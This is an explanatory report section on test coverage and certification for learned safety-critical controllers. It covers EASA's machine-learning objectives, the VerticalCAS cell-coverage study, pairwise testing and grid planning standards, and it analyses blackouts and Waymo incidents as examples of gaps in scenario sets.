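The experiments with MDPFuzz, STARLA, DiCriTest and the failure predictor used cars, aircraft, simulated robots and small control problems, and none involved a power grid or an industrial plant. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) identifies only a few early attempts at falsification, even for learned control systems in general.

MDPFuzz changes only the initial state of a simulation, which suits a ten-second drive. A grid simulation can cover weeks, and what happens on the twentieth day may depend little on the first hour. A version for grids would have to change the weather, the loads and the timing of outages during the run, and check that each altered series could occur. Without that check, it might lower the reward with an unrealistic series, such as a cold spell over one town while its neighbours stay warm.

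## Coverage as a certification requirement

Aviation authorities approve equipment before it carries passengers, so they cannot wait for failures to appear in service. For conventional flight software, they rely partly on measures of test coverage such as modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now wants developers of neural networks to show that their data cover all the conditions in which the network will work. Grid planners have also long had to study a prescribed list of conditions, but that list applies to the grid, not to the data used to develop a learned controller.

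### The operational design domain

An "operational design domain" is the written description of the conditions a system is designed for. The term comes from automated driving. The automotive definition that Wiesbrock quotes includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as road features that must be present or absent.

In aviation, the main text is EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02, published in March 2024. It describes the domain through operating parameters, such as altitude, with their ranges and the dependencies between them. Some elements, such as weather conditions or airspace structure, are described only in words. Subject experts should check that the list is correct and complete.

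For a grid controller, the domain might be a total load of 30% to 100% of the maximum, any level of wind and solar output, and up to two lines out of service. The dependencies between variables matter as much as their ranges. If the developer does not specify that solar output is zero at night, the domain includes full solar output at midnight, and the data would need scenarios for it.

A developer can also raise a coverage score by narrowing the domain. If the domain description allows only one line to be out at a time, a data set can cover the whole domain without including any double outages. The score is then correct, but there is no evidence of how the controller performs when two lines fail.

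### Complete and representative data

In its concept paper, EASA asks for data sets that are complete and representative. A data set is complete if it covers every part of the domain. One suggested check divides the domain into hypercubes (multidimensional cells) and counts the points in each. A data set is representative if its points are independent and follow the right distribution, which the developer can check with standard statistical tests such as the chi-square test.

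The two properties pull in different directions. Suppose the developer of the controller for the 100-cell grid runs ten scenarios in every cell. At that resolution the set is complete. But if the cell for still, frosty evenings accounts for one hour in 10,000, a representative set of 1,000 scenarios would contain 0.1 of them on average, not ten. The chi-square test adds up the following quantity over all cells:

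(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The frosty cell alone contributes 980 to the total, and a total of about 123 is enough to reject the set at the usual 5% level. The test is unreliable for cells with such low expected counts, so statisticians normally merge them into their neighbours. But merging here would hide the corner that the completeness check is meant to protect.

One large set can satisfy both requirements, but the rarest cell determines its size. The developer would need to draw about 30,000 scenarios in proportion to real use to have a 95% chance of including at least one frosty evening.

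### EASA's objectives

The concept paper states objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Below most objectives it suggests how to meet them, under the heading "anticipated means of compliance". These objectives deal with coverage:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Coverage in the anticipated means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 | Verify the data throughout data management | Review the data sets for completeness and representativeness |
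| DM-08 | Confirm that the domain and the data sets are appropriate | Check that the test data cover the whole domain |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model over the whole domain | Test ordinary cases as well as edge and corner cases throughout the domain |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained model is complete | Evaluate performance over all pairs of domain parameters, and stability over the whole domain |
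| IMP-12 | Confirm that verification of the finished component is complete | Evaluate performance over all pairs of domain parameters |

Stefani and colleagues overstate the force of EASA's guidelines when they write that the guidelines mandate complete coverage. Objective LM-12 does call for verification over the whole domain, but it concerns the trained model's stability, meaning how its output responds to small disturbances such as sensor noise. For the data sets, the coverage wording appears in the suggested means of compliance. Under DM-08, the test data need only the "necessary level" of completeness and representativeness, which the guidelines do not define. EASA also says that the guidelines are not yet definitive guidance, although it may apply them to an individual project through a formal review item.

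The paper does set firm rules on the independence of test data. For safety-related applications, the test set should share no data points with the training or validation sets. A developer who corrects the training data after a poor test result may need a new test set. Test data should ideally come from real operation, with synthetic data for conditions such as the limits of the flight envelope, but if a network imitates a detailed simulation model, all its test data may come from that model. The equivalent for a grid would be a network trained to reproduce a power-flow solver.

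Objective LM-04 asks for a guarantee that does not involve cells. The applicant should give a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error in operation. One classical limit for N training examples is

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit does not hold. With two million examples, a d of 10,000 and a δ of 5%, the gap could be as large as 17 percentage points, so the limit would be useless for a system that must fail less than once in a million uses. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests calculating limits from test results instead, but these require a large test set, as the 3/n limit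 does.

### Rules still in draft

As of early December 2026, none of this was a general legal requirement. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026.

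Issue 02 of the concept paper excludes systems that keep learning in operation, such as a network that retrains itself on each day's grid data. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, which many experimental grid controllers use, and advanced automation, where the human user may not be present.

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are jointly writing the industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement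 learning is due in June 2027.

An applicant therefore knows roughly what EASA wants to see but has no approved way to produce it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) also notes the lack of regulatory guidelines on tools and methods for meeting the objectives.

### Attempts to measure completeness

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find such methods. The MLEAP Consortium, made up of the companies Airbus Protect and Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE, published its final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval*, in 2024. The consortium worked on three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft from photographs, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

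The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness and reviewed over 80 references. It tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on the three applications.

One of the methods is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots every point along two or three of them. EASA's concept paper, drawing on an interim MLEAP report, says that the points should fill the plot evenly and that a cluster or an empty area may indicate incomplete data. Such a plot can miss a gap. For example, data covering the surface of a ball fill a whole disc in two dimensions, although the inside of the ball is empty. A cluster can also be a false alarm, because a grid's real operating points are concentrated in the ordinary hours.

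The MLEAP Consortium found that no method could isolate even a few of the influencing factors, since most had been designed for other purposes. The methods' output remained "fuzzy" and needed careful analysis by experts, and the tests on speech data gave no helpful results. The consortium dismissed few of the methods but concluded that none was sufficient alone. It recommends first using the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what is still missing.

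ForMuLA, a 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, came closer to a direct completeness check. As Stefani and colleagues describe it, the report proposed dividing the domain into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. The demonstration tabulated mission patterns against operating environments, and the assessors judged the distribution by eye. The report did not specify how small the subspaces should be.

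Inspecting the table by eye is reasonable when it crosses only two categories. With five mission patterns and four environments, for example, an empty cell would be obvious. But nobody can inspect a table with 20 dimensions, and two reviewers could disagree about whether three examples in a cell are enough.

### The VerticalCAS study

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried to turn the completeness check into a calculation. Their example is VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. The table lists its five variables and the number of cells for each.

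| Variable | Range | Cells at first | Cells in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 options | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

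The method starts by grouping related parameters. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation could become one parameter. The developer should then temporarily split the group to check that it hides no dangerous behaviour. VerticalCAS has so few variables that the researchers skipped this step. For a grid with 99 loads it would be essential, but also risky, because whether a given regional total overloads a line can depend on which town uses the power.

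The developer then analyzes dependencies. Some follow exactly from physics, and the developer can use these to delete impossible cells. Others are statistical, such as the link between cold weather and high demand. A vine copula can describe such a link but does not make any combination impossible, so removing a cell because it is unlikely requires the regulator's consent.

In VerticalCAS, the researchers used two exact rules. The first depends on how far an aircraft can climb or descend in the time left. They count a vertical distance below 100 feet as a near collision. The intruder flies level, and the other aircraft can change altitude by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With t seconds left, a near collision is possible only if the present altitude difference is at most

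100 + 53.3 × t feet

With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, so the cells beyond it are unnecessary. With more than about 26 seconds left, the limit exceeds 1,500 feet and removes no cells. The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the lower one is descending.

Together, the rules reduce the number of cells by 60.2%, from 192,000 to 76,416. The altitude limit removes about a fifth of the original cells, and the second rule removes half of the remainder.

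The second rule discards combinations relevant to safety, although the paper states that this reduction discards none. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 20 feet below the intruder and descending at 100 feet per minute, ten seconds before they pass. The aircraft are moving apart, yet they will pass with only 37 feet between them. The rule also does not account for wrong advice from the network, which could make an aircraft that is safely descending away from the intruder climb back into its path. A test of the network should check for that mistake. The altitude limit avoids this problem because it allows for the fastest possible climb or descent.

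Before either rule was applied, fixing the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory had already removed 99.7% of the 55 million cells. The researchers justify this by saying that their study was meant to check advice for different encounter geometries. Even so, covering the remaining cells gives no evidence about climbing or descending intruders, and the results may apply to only one of the nine possible previous advisories.

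The size of the cells should depend on how critical each parameter is, with finer cells where small differences affect safety. For this demonstration, the researchers used equal cells, each 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320.

They then compared the cells with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations:

| | Before the two rules | After the two rules |
|---|---|---|
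| Cells | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Cells with data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

The dataset had enough rows that spreading them uniformly at random over the 192,000 cells would have left only about seven cells empty. Instead, the rows were concentrated in far fewer cells, with an average of about 305 rows per occupied cell. They came from simulations not designed for coverage, and more than two thirds of the occupied cells were among those that the rules deleted.

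The useful output is the list of 74,415 cells that still need data. A program can turn each cell back into an altitude difference, a vertical speed and a time, and the developer builds a new scenario from these values. One 60-second encounter passes through up to 60 cells as the time runs down, so covering the list would take fewer than 74,415 simulations. The developer repeats the check until the list is empty.

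### A covered cell is not a safe cell

A single data point is enough to cover a cell, however the system behaves there. Stefani and colleagues note that covering a cell therefore meets only the first of Voas's three conditions for exposing a fault.

A covered cell can still be unsafe. For example, one cell covers altitude differences of 90 to 120 feet, vertical speeds of 0 to 200 feet per minute towards the intruder, and 10 to 11 seconds left before the aircraft pass. At one corner of this cell, an aircraft 120 feet below the intruder flies level and passes 120 feet below it. At another, an aircraft 90 feet below climbs at 200 feet per minute with 11 seconds left and passes 53 feet below, which counts as a near collision. The correct advice may differ between the two, so testing one cannot confirm that the controller gives the correct advice in the other.

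Smaller cells would reduce this problem but require more tests. More tests per cell would also help, but by the 3/n rule, bounding the failure rate at 1% in each of the 76,416 cells would take about 23 million tests without a failure.

The score also applies only to the inputs, so Stefani and colleagues regard coverage of the network's internal activity as a complement. The experiments on neuron coverage, however, give little reason to expect much from the existing scores for internal activity.

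### Covering pairs and triples

Software testers have a cheaper alternative to testing every combination. In t-way coverage, the tests need to include every combination of values for any t parameters, but not for all the parameters at once. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, describe the method. For tests that respect all the constraints, the score is

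t-way coverage = (valid combinations of t values that appear in at least one test) / (all valid combinations of t values)

With three parameters of two values each, there are eight full combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Load | Wind | Line 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | In service |
| 2 | High | Low | Out |
| 3 | Low | High | Out |
| 4 | Low | Low | In service |

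Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values, so 2-way coverage is 100%. However, the tests would miss a failure that occurs only when load is high, wind is high and line 7 is out, because no test combines all three conditions.

Covering every pair of values instead of every full combination reduces the number of tests more as parameters are added. Twenty parameters with five values each have 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, full combinations. The same parameters form 190 pairs with 25 value combinations each, or 4,750 value pairs in total. Each test covers 190 of these, so a developer needs at least 25 tests, and in practice somewhat more. There are 142,500 value triples, which is still a manageable number.

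EASA's phrase "all pairs of ODD parameters" in LM-16 reads most naturally as 2-way coverage, which is a much weaker requirement than covering every cell. In VerticalCAS, the three remaining variables have 11,120 value pairs before applying the two rules, but 192,000 cells. An applicant could therefore satisfy this part of LM-16 with a small fraction of the tests that the German researchers consider necessary for DM-08.

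The case for testing pairs comes from experience with ordinary software. Qin and colleagues cite earlier analyses of fault reports, which found that testing all pairs would have detected over 70% of the faults, and testing all triples about 90%. Another study found that 6-way tests would catch nearly all faults. In their own experiments on open-source programs, Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites and found that the share of value combinations covered was a valid predictor of the faults detected.

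This evidence is stronger than the evidence for any neuron coverage score, but it comes from programs that people wrote. A programmer's mistake often involves one or two settings, such as a particular browser on a particular network. A neural network combines all its inputs in every layer, so its mistakes may depend on small contributions from dozens of loads. Reducing each load to five values also discards the differences within each band. It would take a similar study of learned controllers to show whether most of their failures involve so few parameters.

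### Every cell or expected use

Stefani and colleagues aim to cover every cell, however unlikely it is. They contrast this with RELAI, a 2016 scheme that samples inputs according to an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

Wiesbrock argues for sampling by expected use and shows how to build a profile of that use for a complex domain. The developer lists the objects and conditions that can occur, divides each into classes, and then assigns probabilities. If three sevenths of the pets in a picture collection are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, a black dog has a probability of one seventh. A complete table of such conditional probabilities would be unmanageable for a railway. The developer therefore specifies only how common each class is and how the main quantities depend on each other, and an algorithm fills in the rest.

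Wiesbrock recommends dividing the classes further until the system is equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. This is stricter than a fixed cell size, and Wiesbrock admits that it is hardly achievable in practice. Wiesbrock also rejects combinatorial selection, such as pairwise testing, for AI systems because it ignores how often the combinations occur. In Wiesbrock's experiments on a simple example, even rough statistical models did better.

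Each approach finds faults that the other is likely to miss. Suppose a controller for the 100-cell grid has two faults. One affects 2% of the scenarios in a common cell, and the other affects every scenario in a very rare cell. The developer can run 1,000 tests.

| Fault | Probability of the cell | Failures within the cell | Chance of finding it with ten tests per cell | Chance of finding it with 1,000 tests by expected use |
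|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| Rare | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The common fault causes 200 times as many failures, so if all failures are equally serious, the developer should sample by expected use. This is also the only kind of sampling that directly produces a failure rate a regulator can compare with a target.

The best argument for covering every cell is that the estimated probabilities can be wrong. The developer may have only a few cold winters on record, and the profile changes when households install electric heating. A list of untested cells stays valid after such a change. Failures in rare cells may also do the most damage, since an ordinary overload might cost some money, but a failure on the coldest evening could leave a city without heat.

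A developer can combine the approaches by testing every cell and then weighting the results:

failure probability = Σ (probability of the cell) × (failure rate in the cell)

Ten tests per cell are too few for this, because ten passes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% in that cell. The common cells need many more. But the developer can update the weights when the profile changes without repeating tests that are still valid, and every rare cell is tested. Stefani and colleagues' optional filter saves tests by removing unlikely cells, but it brings back the dependence on estimated probabilities that complete coverage avoids.

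### What grid planners must study

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its planning standard, TPL-001, requires planners to simulate whether the future grid can withstand certain events. It sorts them into eight categories:

| Category | Event |
|---|---|
| P0 | No loss |
| P1 | Loss of one generator, line, transformer or similar element |
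| P2 | Another single event, such as a short circuit on a section of busbar or inside a circuit breaker |
| P3 | Loss of a generator, then adjustments to the grid, then loss of another element |
| P4 | A short circuit, followed by a circuit breaker that fails to open |
| P5 | A short circuit, followed by a failure of protection equipment |
| P6 | Loss of a line, transformer or similar element, then adjustments, then loss of another |
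| P7 | Loss of two circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a direct-current line |

Planners must also consider extreme events, such as the loss of an entire substation.

Engineers chose the categories on this list by the causes of the events, and the list is neither a complete set of cells nor a sample by expected use. Category P7, for example, covers circuits that share a tower, which random selection treats like any other pair. Planners may simulate only the events in each category that they expect to have more severe effects, as long as they can explain the selection. The list's value therefore depends on how well planners judge severity.

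The standard covers outages in much more detail than operating points. Near-term studies must include peak load in two years and off-peak load in one, along with variations in conditions such as the load forecast. These cases might occupy only a few cells of the 100-cell grid. A newer standard, TPL-008, adds studies of extreme heat and cold.

Categories P3 and P6 involve two losses with adjustments between them, and planners currently assume what adjustments the operators would make. If a learned controller makes them instead, its decision determines the state in which the second loss occurs, so a developer would have to run the controller inside the simulation. The VerticalCAS method would also need changes, because it excludes categorical variables with no natural order, and the identity of a failed line is one.

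TPL-001 sets no requirements for the data used to train a controller, and no other NERC standard appears to do so. For safety-critical machine learning in general, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that new standards, regulations and testing methods are still needed.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk, and this could include a learned grid controller. The Act requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose, but it does not prescribe cells, pairs or a coverage score.

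In June 2026, the European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments to the Act and to the regulation that governs EASA. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports that the amendments now apply and align the evaluation of safety-critical AI in aviation with the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's original proposal would have postponed the high-risk obligations for electricity supply until December 2027 at the latest.

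## Operating states that real scenario sets missed

Planning standards and certification rules can list only conditions that somebody has thought of. Investigations of real incidents show what some of these lists and the simulators used with them left out. Three of the incidents described here occurred on power grids in Australia, the United States and Europe. Learned controllers caused none of them, but developers would train such controllers with the same kinds of scenario lists and grid models. The other incidents involve driverless cars from Waymo, whose driving system relies partly on neural networks.

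A scenario set can fall short in four ways. The developer may leave a variable out of the model. The model may include every variable, but they may combine in reality in a way that nobody studied. The simulator may give the wrong outcome for a scenario that is in the set. Or the tests may cover each case separately, although many can occur at once.

### Wind turbines that counted voltage dips

On 28 September 2016, all of South Australia lost power. Two tornadoes had damaged transmission lines about 170 kilometres apart at almost the same time, according to a minister's summary to the Parliament of South Australia (2017). Three lines disconnected, and a rapid series of short circuits caused six sudden voltage disturbances.

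Wind turbines normally stay connected through a brief dip in voltage, which engineers call riding through a fault. But at some wind farms, a setting limited how many dips the turbines would ride through. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) investigated South Australia's 2016 blackout in *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017). InDaily (2017) quotes AEMO's finding that every operating wind farm rode through the dips until some reached this limit. Nine wind farms then cut their output by a total of 456 megawatts, voltages across the system became unstable, and the main connection to neighbouring Victoria overloaded.

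AEMO's grid models did not include the limit, and InDaily's *Wind farms blindsided by "sleeping dog" shutdown system* (2016) reported that it also surprised a wind-farm operator. AGL, which owned some of the wind farms, replied that its turbines had ridden through at least three dips and had met their design, performance standards and licence conditions. AGL's reply is compatible with AEMO's finding, because the turbines did what their settings required.

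The missing variable was the number of recent dips. Suppose a turbine rides through five dips in two minutes and disconnects at the sixth. A developer could simulate a single short circuit at every operating point, then every pair and triple of short circuits, and the turbine would stay connected each time. The outcome depends on history as well as on the present operating point, as with the line in the earlier example that disconnects after two overloaded quarter-hours.

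The line outages were also unusual. A contingency list that includes pairs of circuits on the same towers would contain the two that failed together, but not the combination of those two with a third line 170 kilometres away. Adding this combination would not have been enough, because a simulation in which turbines never disconnect leaves out the loss of 456 megawatts that preceded the voltage instability.

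### Data centres that disconnected themselves

A similar counter contributed to a disturbance in Virginia on the evening of 10 July 2024. Power Magazine traces the disturbance to a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, which failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Protection equipment automatically reconnects such lines in case the problem has cleared, but if the short circuit is permanent, each attempt causes another voltage dip.

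About 1,500 megawatts of load, mostly data centres, then disconnected from the grid. Bauer (2025), in a presentation for the standards body NERC, describes the centres' protection logic as "3 strikes you're out". A centre that has switched to its own backup supply can keep its computers running, so its event log may show no problem, as Power Magazine points out.

Grid operators had not expected this. According to Modern Power Systems' summary of NERC's review, planners had traditionally prepared for large losses of generation, not for simultaneous losses of load on this scale. When a power plant disconnects, there is too little generation, so the frequency falls. When load disconnects, there is too much, so the frequency rises. The voltage also rises because less power flows through the lines.

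Planners must study the loss of any single line, so the required set included the initial event. The gap was in the simulated response. A model that keeps all the data centres connected would show the grid continuing to operate after losing one line, and a developer would count the scenario as covered and passed.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns planners that large voltage-sensitive loads can disconnect even when protection equipment clears a fault normally. Bauer (2025) proposes requiring, before a large load connects to the grid, a model of how it responds to disturbances, and notes that engineers still need to find out how each facility behaves.

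The losses continued after the problem was identified. PJM, which operates the affected grid, reports another loss of about 1,500 megawatts on 17 February 2025 and its largest yet on 22 July 2026. In the July event, PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, while NERC allows 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the centres were disconnecting too early.

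The recipes for PF∆ and GridSFM remove lines or generators but never a large block of load. Their random loads might produce an operating point like the one after the data centres disconnected, but they do not include the sudden jump to that point, which a controller would have to recognize. A controller trained only on losses of generation might respond to any large disturbance by raising output, which would worsen the imbalance after a loss of load.

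### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power completely, and there were brief disturbances in a small area of southwest France, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*. An expert panel of 49 members investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors:

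- oscillations in the grid
- gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power
- differences in how voltage was regulated
- rapid reductions in output and disconnections of generators in Spain
- uneven capabilities for stabilizing the grid.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes that day's blackout as the first in the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections together with rising voltage. Grid engineers were familiar with both, but the combination was new. A generator that absorbs reactive power holds the local voltage down. If high voltage causes it to disconnect, the voltage rises further, and the next generator may disconnect too.

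Scenarios drawn from earlier European blackouts would therefore have missed this sequence. Someone may still have simulated it, but the methods in the earlier sections would not readily find it. PF∆'s most stressed cases are heavily loaded, which usually means low voltages. The directed walks of Giraud and colleagues search for poorly damped oscillations but do not follow what happens once generators start to disconnect.

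Pairwise testing could have missed it too, because tests can cover every pair of the five factors without including all five at once. A test set that covers every combination would include all five together, but the simulator would still have to reproduce the cascade correctly.

A developer also cannot copy the event exactly into a training set. Digital Substation reports that the grid had too few phasor measurement units, sensors that record voltages and their phase angles many times per second. Investigators could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout, so any simulation of them would be partly guesswork.

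### Thousands of dark traffic lights

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights on major roads. The account of what happened to Waymo's cars comes mainly from the company. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation that their choice is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests came in a spike, and the resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

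By this account, Waymo had planned for a single dark traffic light. The difficulty was that the same staff had to answer confirmation requests about thousands of them. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests per minute. At 20 requests per minute, there is almost no wait. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, even though conditions at each junction are the same. After an hour, a new request has 1,200 others ahead of it and waits half an hour.

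The 7,000 crossings are also weaker evidence than they appear. The figure includes only successful crossings, and the total number of attempts is not given. Even if there had been no failures, the 3/n limit would not apply directly, because all the crossings took place in one city during one power cut.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as arguing that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would probably combine dark traffic lights with blocked roads and overloaded mobile networks, so good performance in a power cut would not be enough proof.

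The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, has adopted rules on some of these matters. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes standards for remote-operations staff and a requirement that driverless cars leave certain areas during a public safety incident. These rules are general and do not establish what caused Waymo's delays.

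### Cars in closed freeway lanes

The evidence on Waymo's freeway incidents includes company filings and a regulator's decision. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States must explain the defect in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA publishes these reports, but the manufacturer writes the descriptions in them.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the Bay Area cars entered the closed lanes because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

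The priority error suggests that testing had not adequately covered a combination of known variables. The system may be able to handle a construction zone or another hazard alone, but when both are present it must choose which to prioritize. Failure to recognize a zone is a different problem, because the system can handle many cone layouts and still fail on another in the same category. The filing does not specify whether a neural network or conventional code was responsible.

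Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that Waymo had already released another update on 6 November to reduce the problem.

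The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and noted that this had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. In one case, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates this to 5 November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but the recall's account of 9 November also mentions three cars, and that date fits KQED's timing better.

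Waymo described the episodes more mildly, as "largely isolated incidents", in a statement quoted by Potter. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the company's statement that nobody was hurt near the Highway 101 site and no collision occurred, and that it had restricted freeway rides in other markets to evaluate performance. The DMV based its decision on the danger to workers inside the closures, so the absence of collisions does not contradict it.

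By autumn, Waymo's list of conditions must have included freeway construction zones, because the company had already recalled its cars over them. On the available evidence, the later entries therefore do not fit any of the four kinds of gap. They look more like the failures of the grid controller described earlier, which fails in 1% of a single covered cell.

The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo's June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That improvement might not have helped a car that encountered police in ordinary moving traffic.

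A flood in April is a clearer example of a known condition that got the wrong response. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down and drove on. Because the car had detected the water, more pictures of floods in the training data might not have changed its decision.

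### Which gaps a higher score could reveal

| Incident | Main gap | Could a higher coverage score have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2016 | Missing variable: the number of recent voltage dips | Not until the developer added that variable |
| Virginia, 2024 | Wrong simulator: data centres stayed connected | No, because the line outage already counted as covered |
| Iberia, 2025 | Known variables in an unstudied combination | Possibly, if the score counted combinations of many variables |
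| San Francisco, 2025 | Many familiar cases at once | Only if the score included the number of simultaneous requests |
| Freeway closures, spring 2026 | Partly an unstudied combination of closures and other hazards | Possibly, for that part |
| Freeway closures, autumn 2026 | None identified: failures in a known condition | No, if one successful test covered the condition |
| Flooded road, 2026 | None identified: wrong response to a recognized condition | No, if the score counted only conditions |

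A coverage score is most useful for finding combinations of conditions that nobody has studied, because a program can list the empty cells and a developer can fill them. The developer still has to include the right variables and count combinations of enough of them. If the simulator is wrong, raising the score could do harm by adding thousands of passed scenarios that rest on the same mistaken assumption. Tests on real equipment would help more, such as measuring how many dips a turbine or data centre will tolerate.

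The classification depends on what the developer counts as part of the model. The Virginia case could equally count as a missing variable, since the data centres' protection also keeps track of disturbances. The South Australia case could count as a wrong simulator, since the simulated turbines stayed connected when the real ones did not. Under either label, dividing load and wind into smaller cells would not have exposed the problem.

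Waymo first responded to the flood by excluding times and places with a high risk of deep water on faster roads, and to the November closures by stopping freeway rides. These restrictions reduce the risk, but they also narrow the operational design domain, which can raise a coverage score without any new tests.

### Incidents chosen after the fact

The incidents in this section cannot show how often scenario sets miss dangerous states, or how many failures a training set with good coverage has prevented, because investigators write long reports on blackouts and not on the days when a grid survives. Suppose storms disconnect three lines on 1,000 occasions and the grid fails on two of them. Someone who read only the blackout investigations would see two failures in two cases, although the true rate is one in 500.

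Hindsight can also make unusual combinations look more important than they are. Twenty variables with two values each form more than a million combinations, but a year has only 8,760 hours, so many calm hours could also have combinations that never occurred before. A blackout during a new combination is therefore not enough to show that the combination caused it, which is why the engineering analysis of the sequence matters.

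Counting the incidents is no more reliable. Waymo's first 13 freeway entries happened on only three dates, so they are not 13 independent events. Even a perfect count would not give a failure rate without the number of closures that the cars passed correctly.

Despite these cases, Waymo's cars overall have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, according to the company's own figures, which Potter reports.

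These figures measure crashes averaged over all driving, so they exclude entries into closed lanes that injured nobody. Rare conditions also have little effect on the average. If closures accounted for one mile in 10,000 and the crash rate there were 100 times as high as elsewhere, the overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%.
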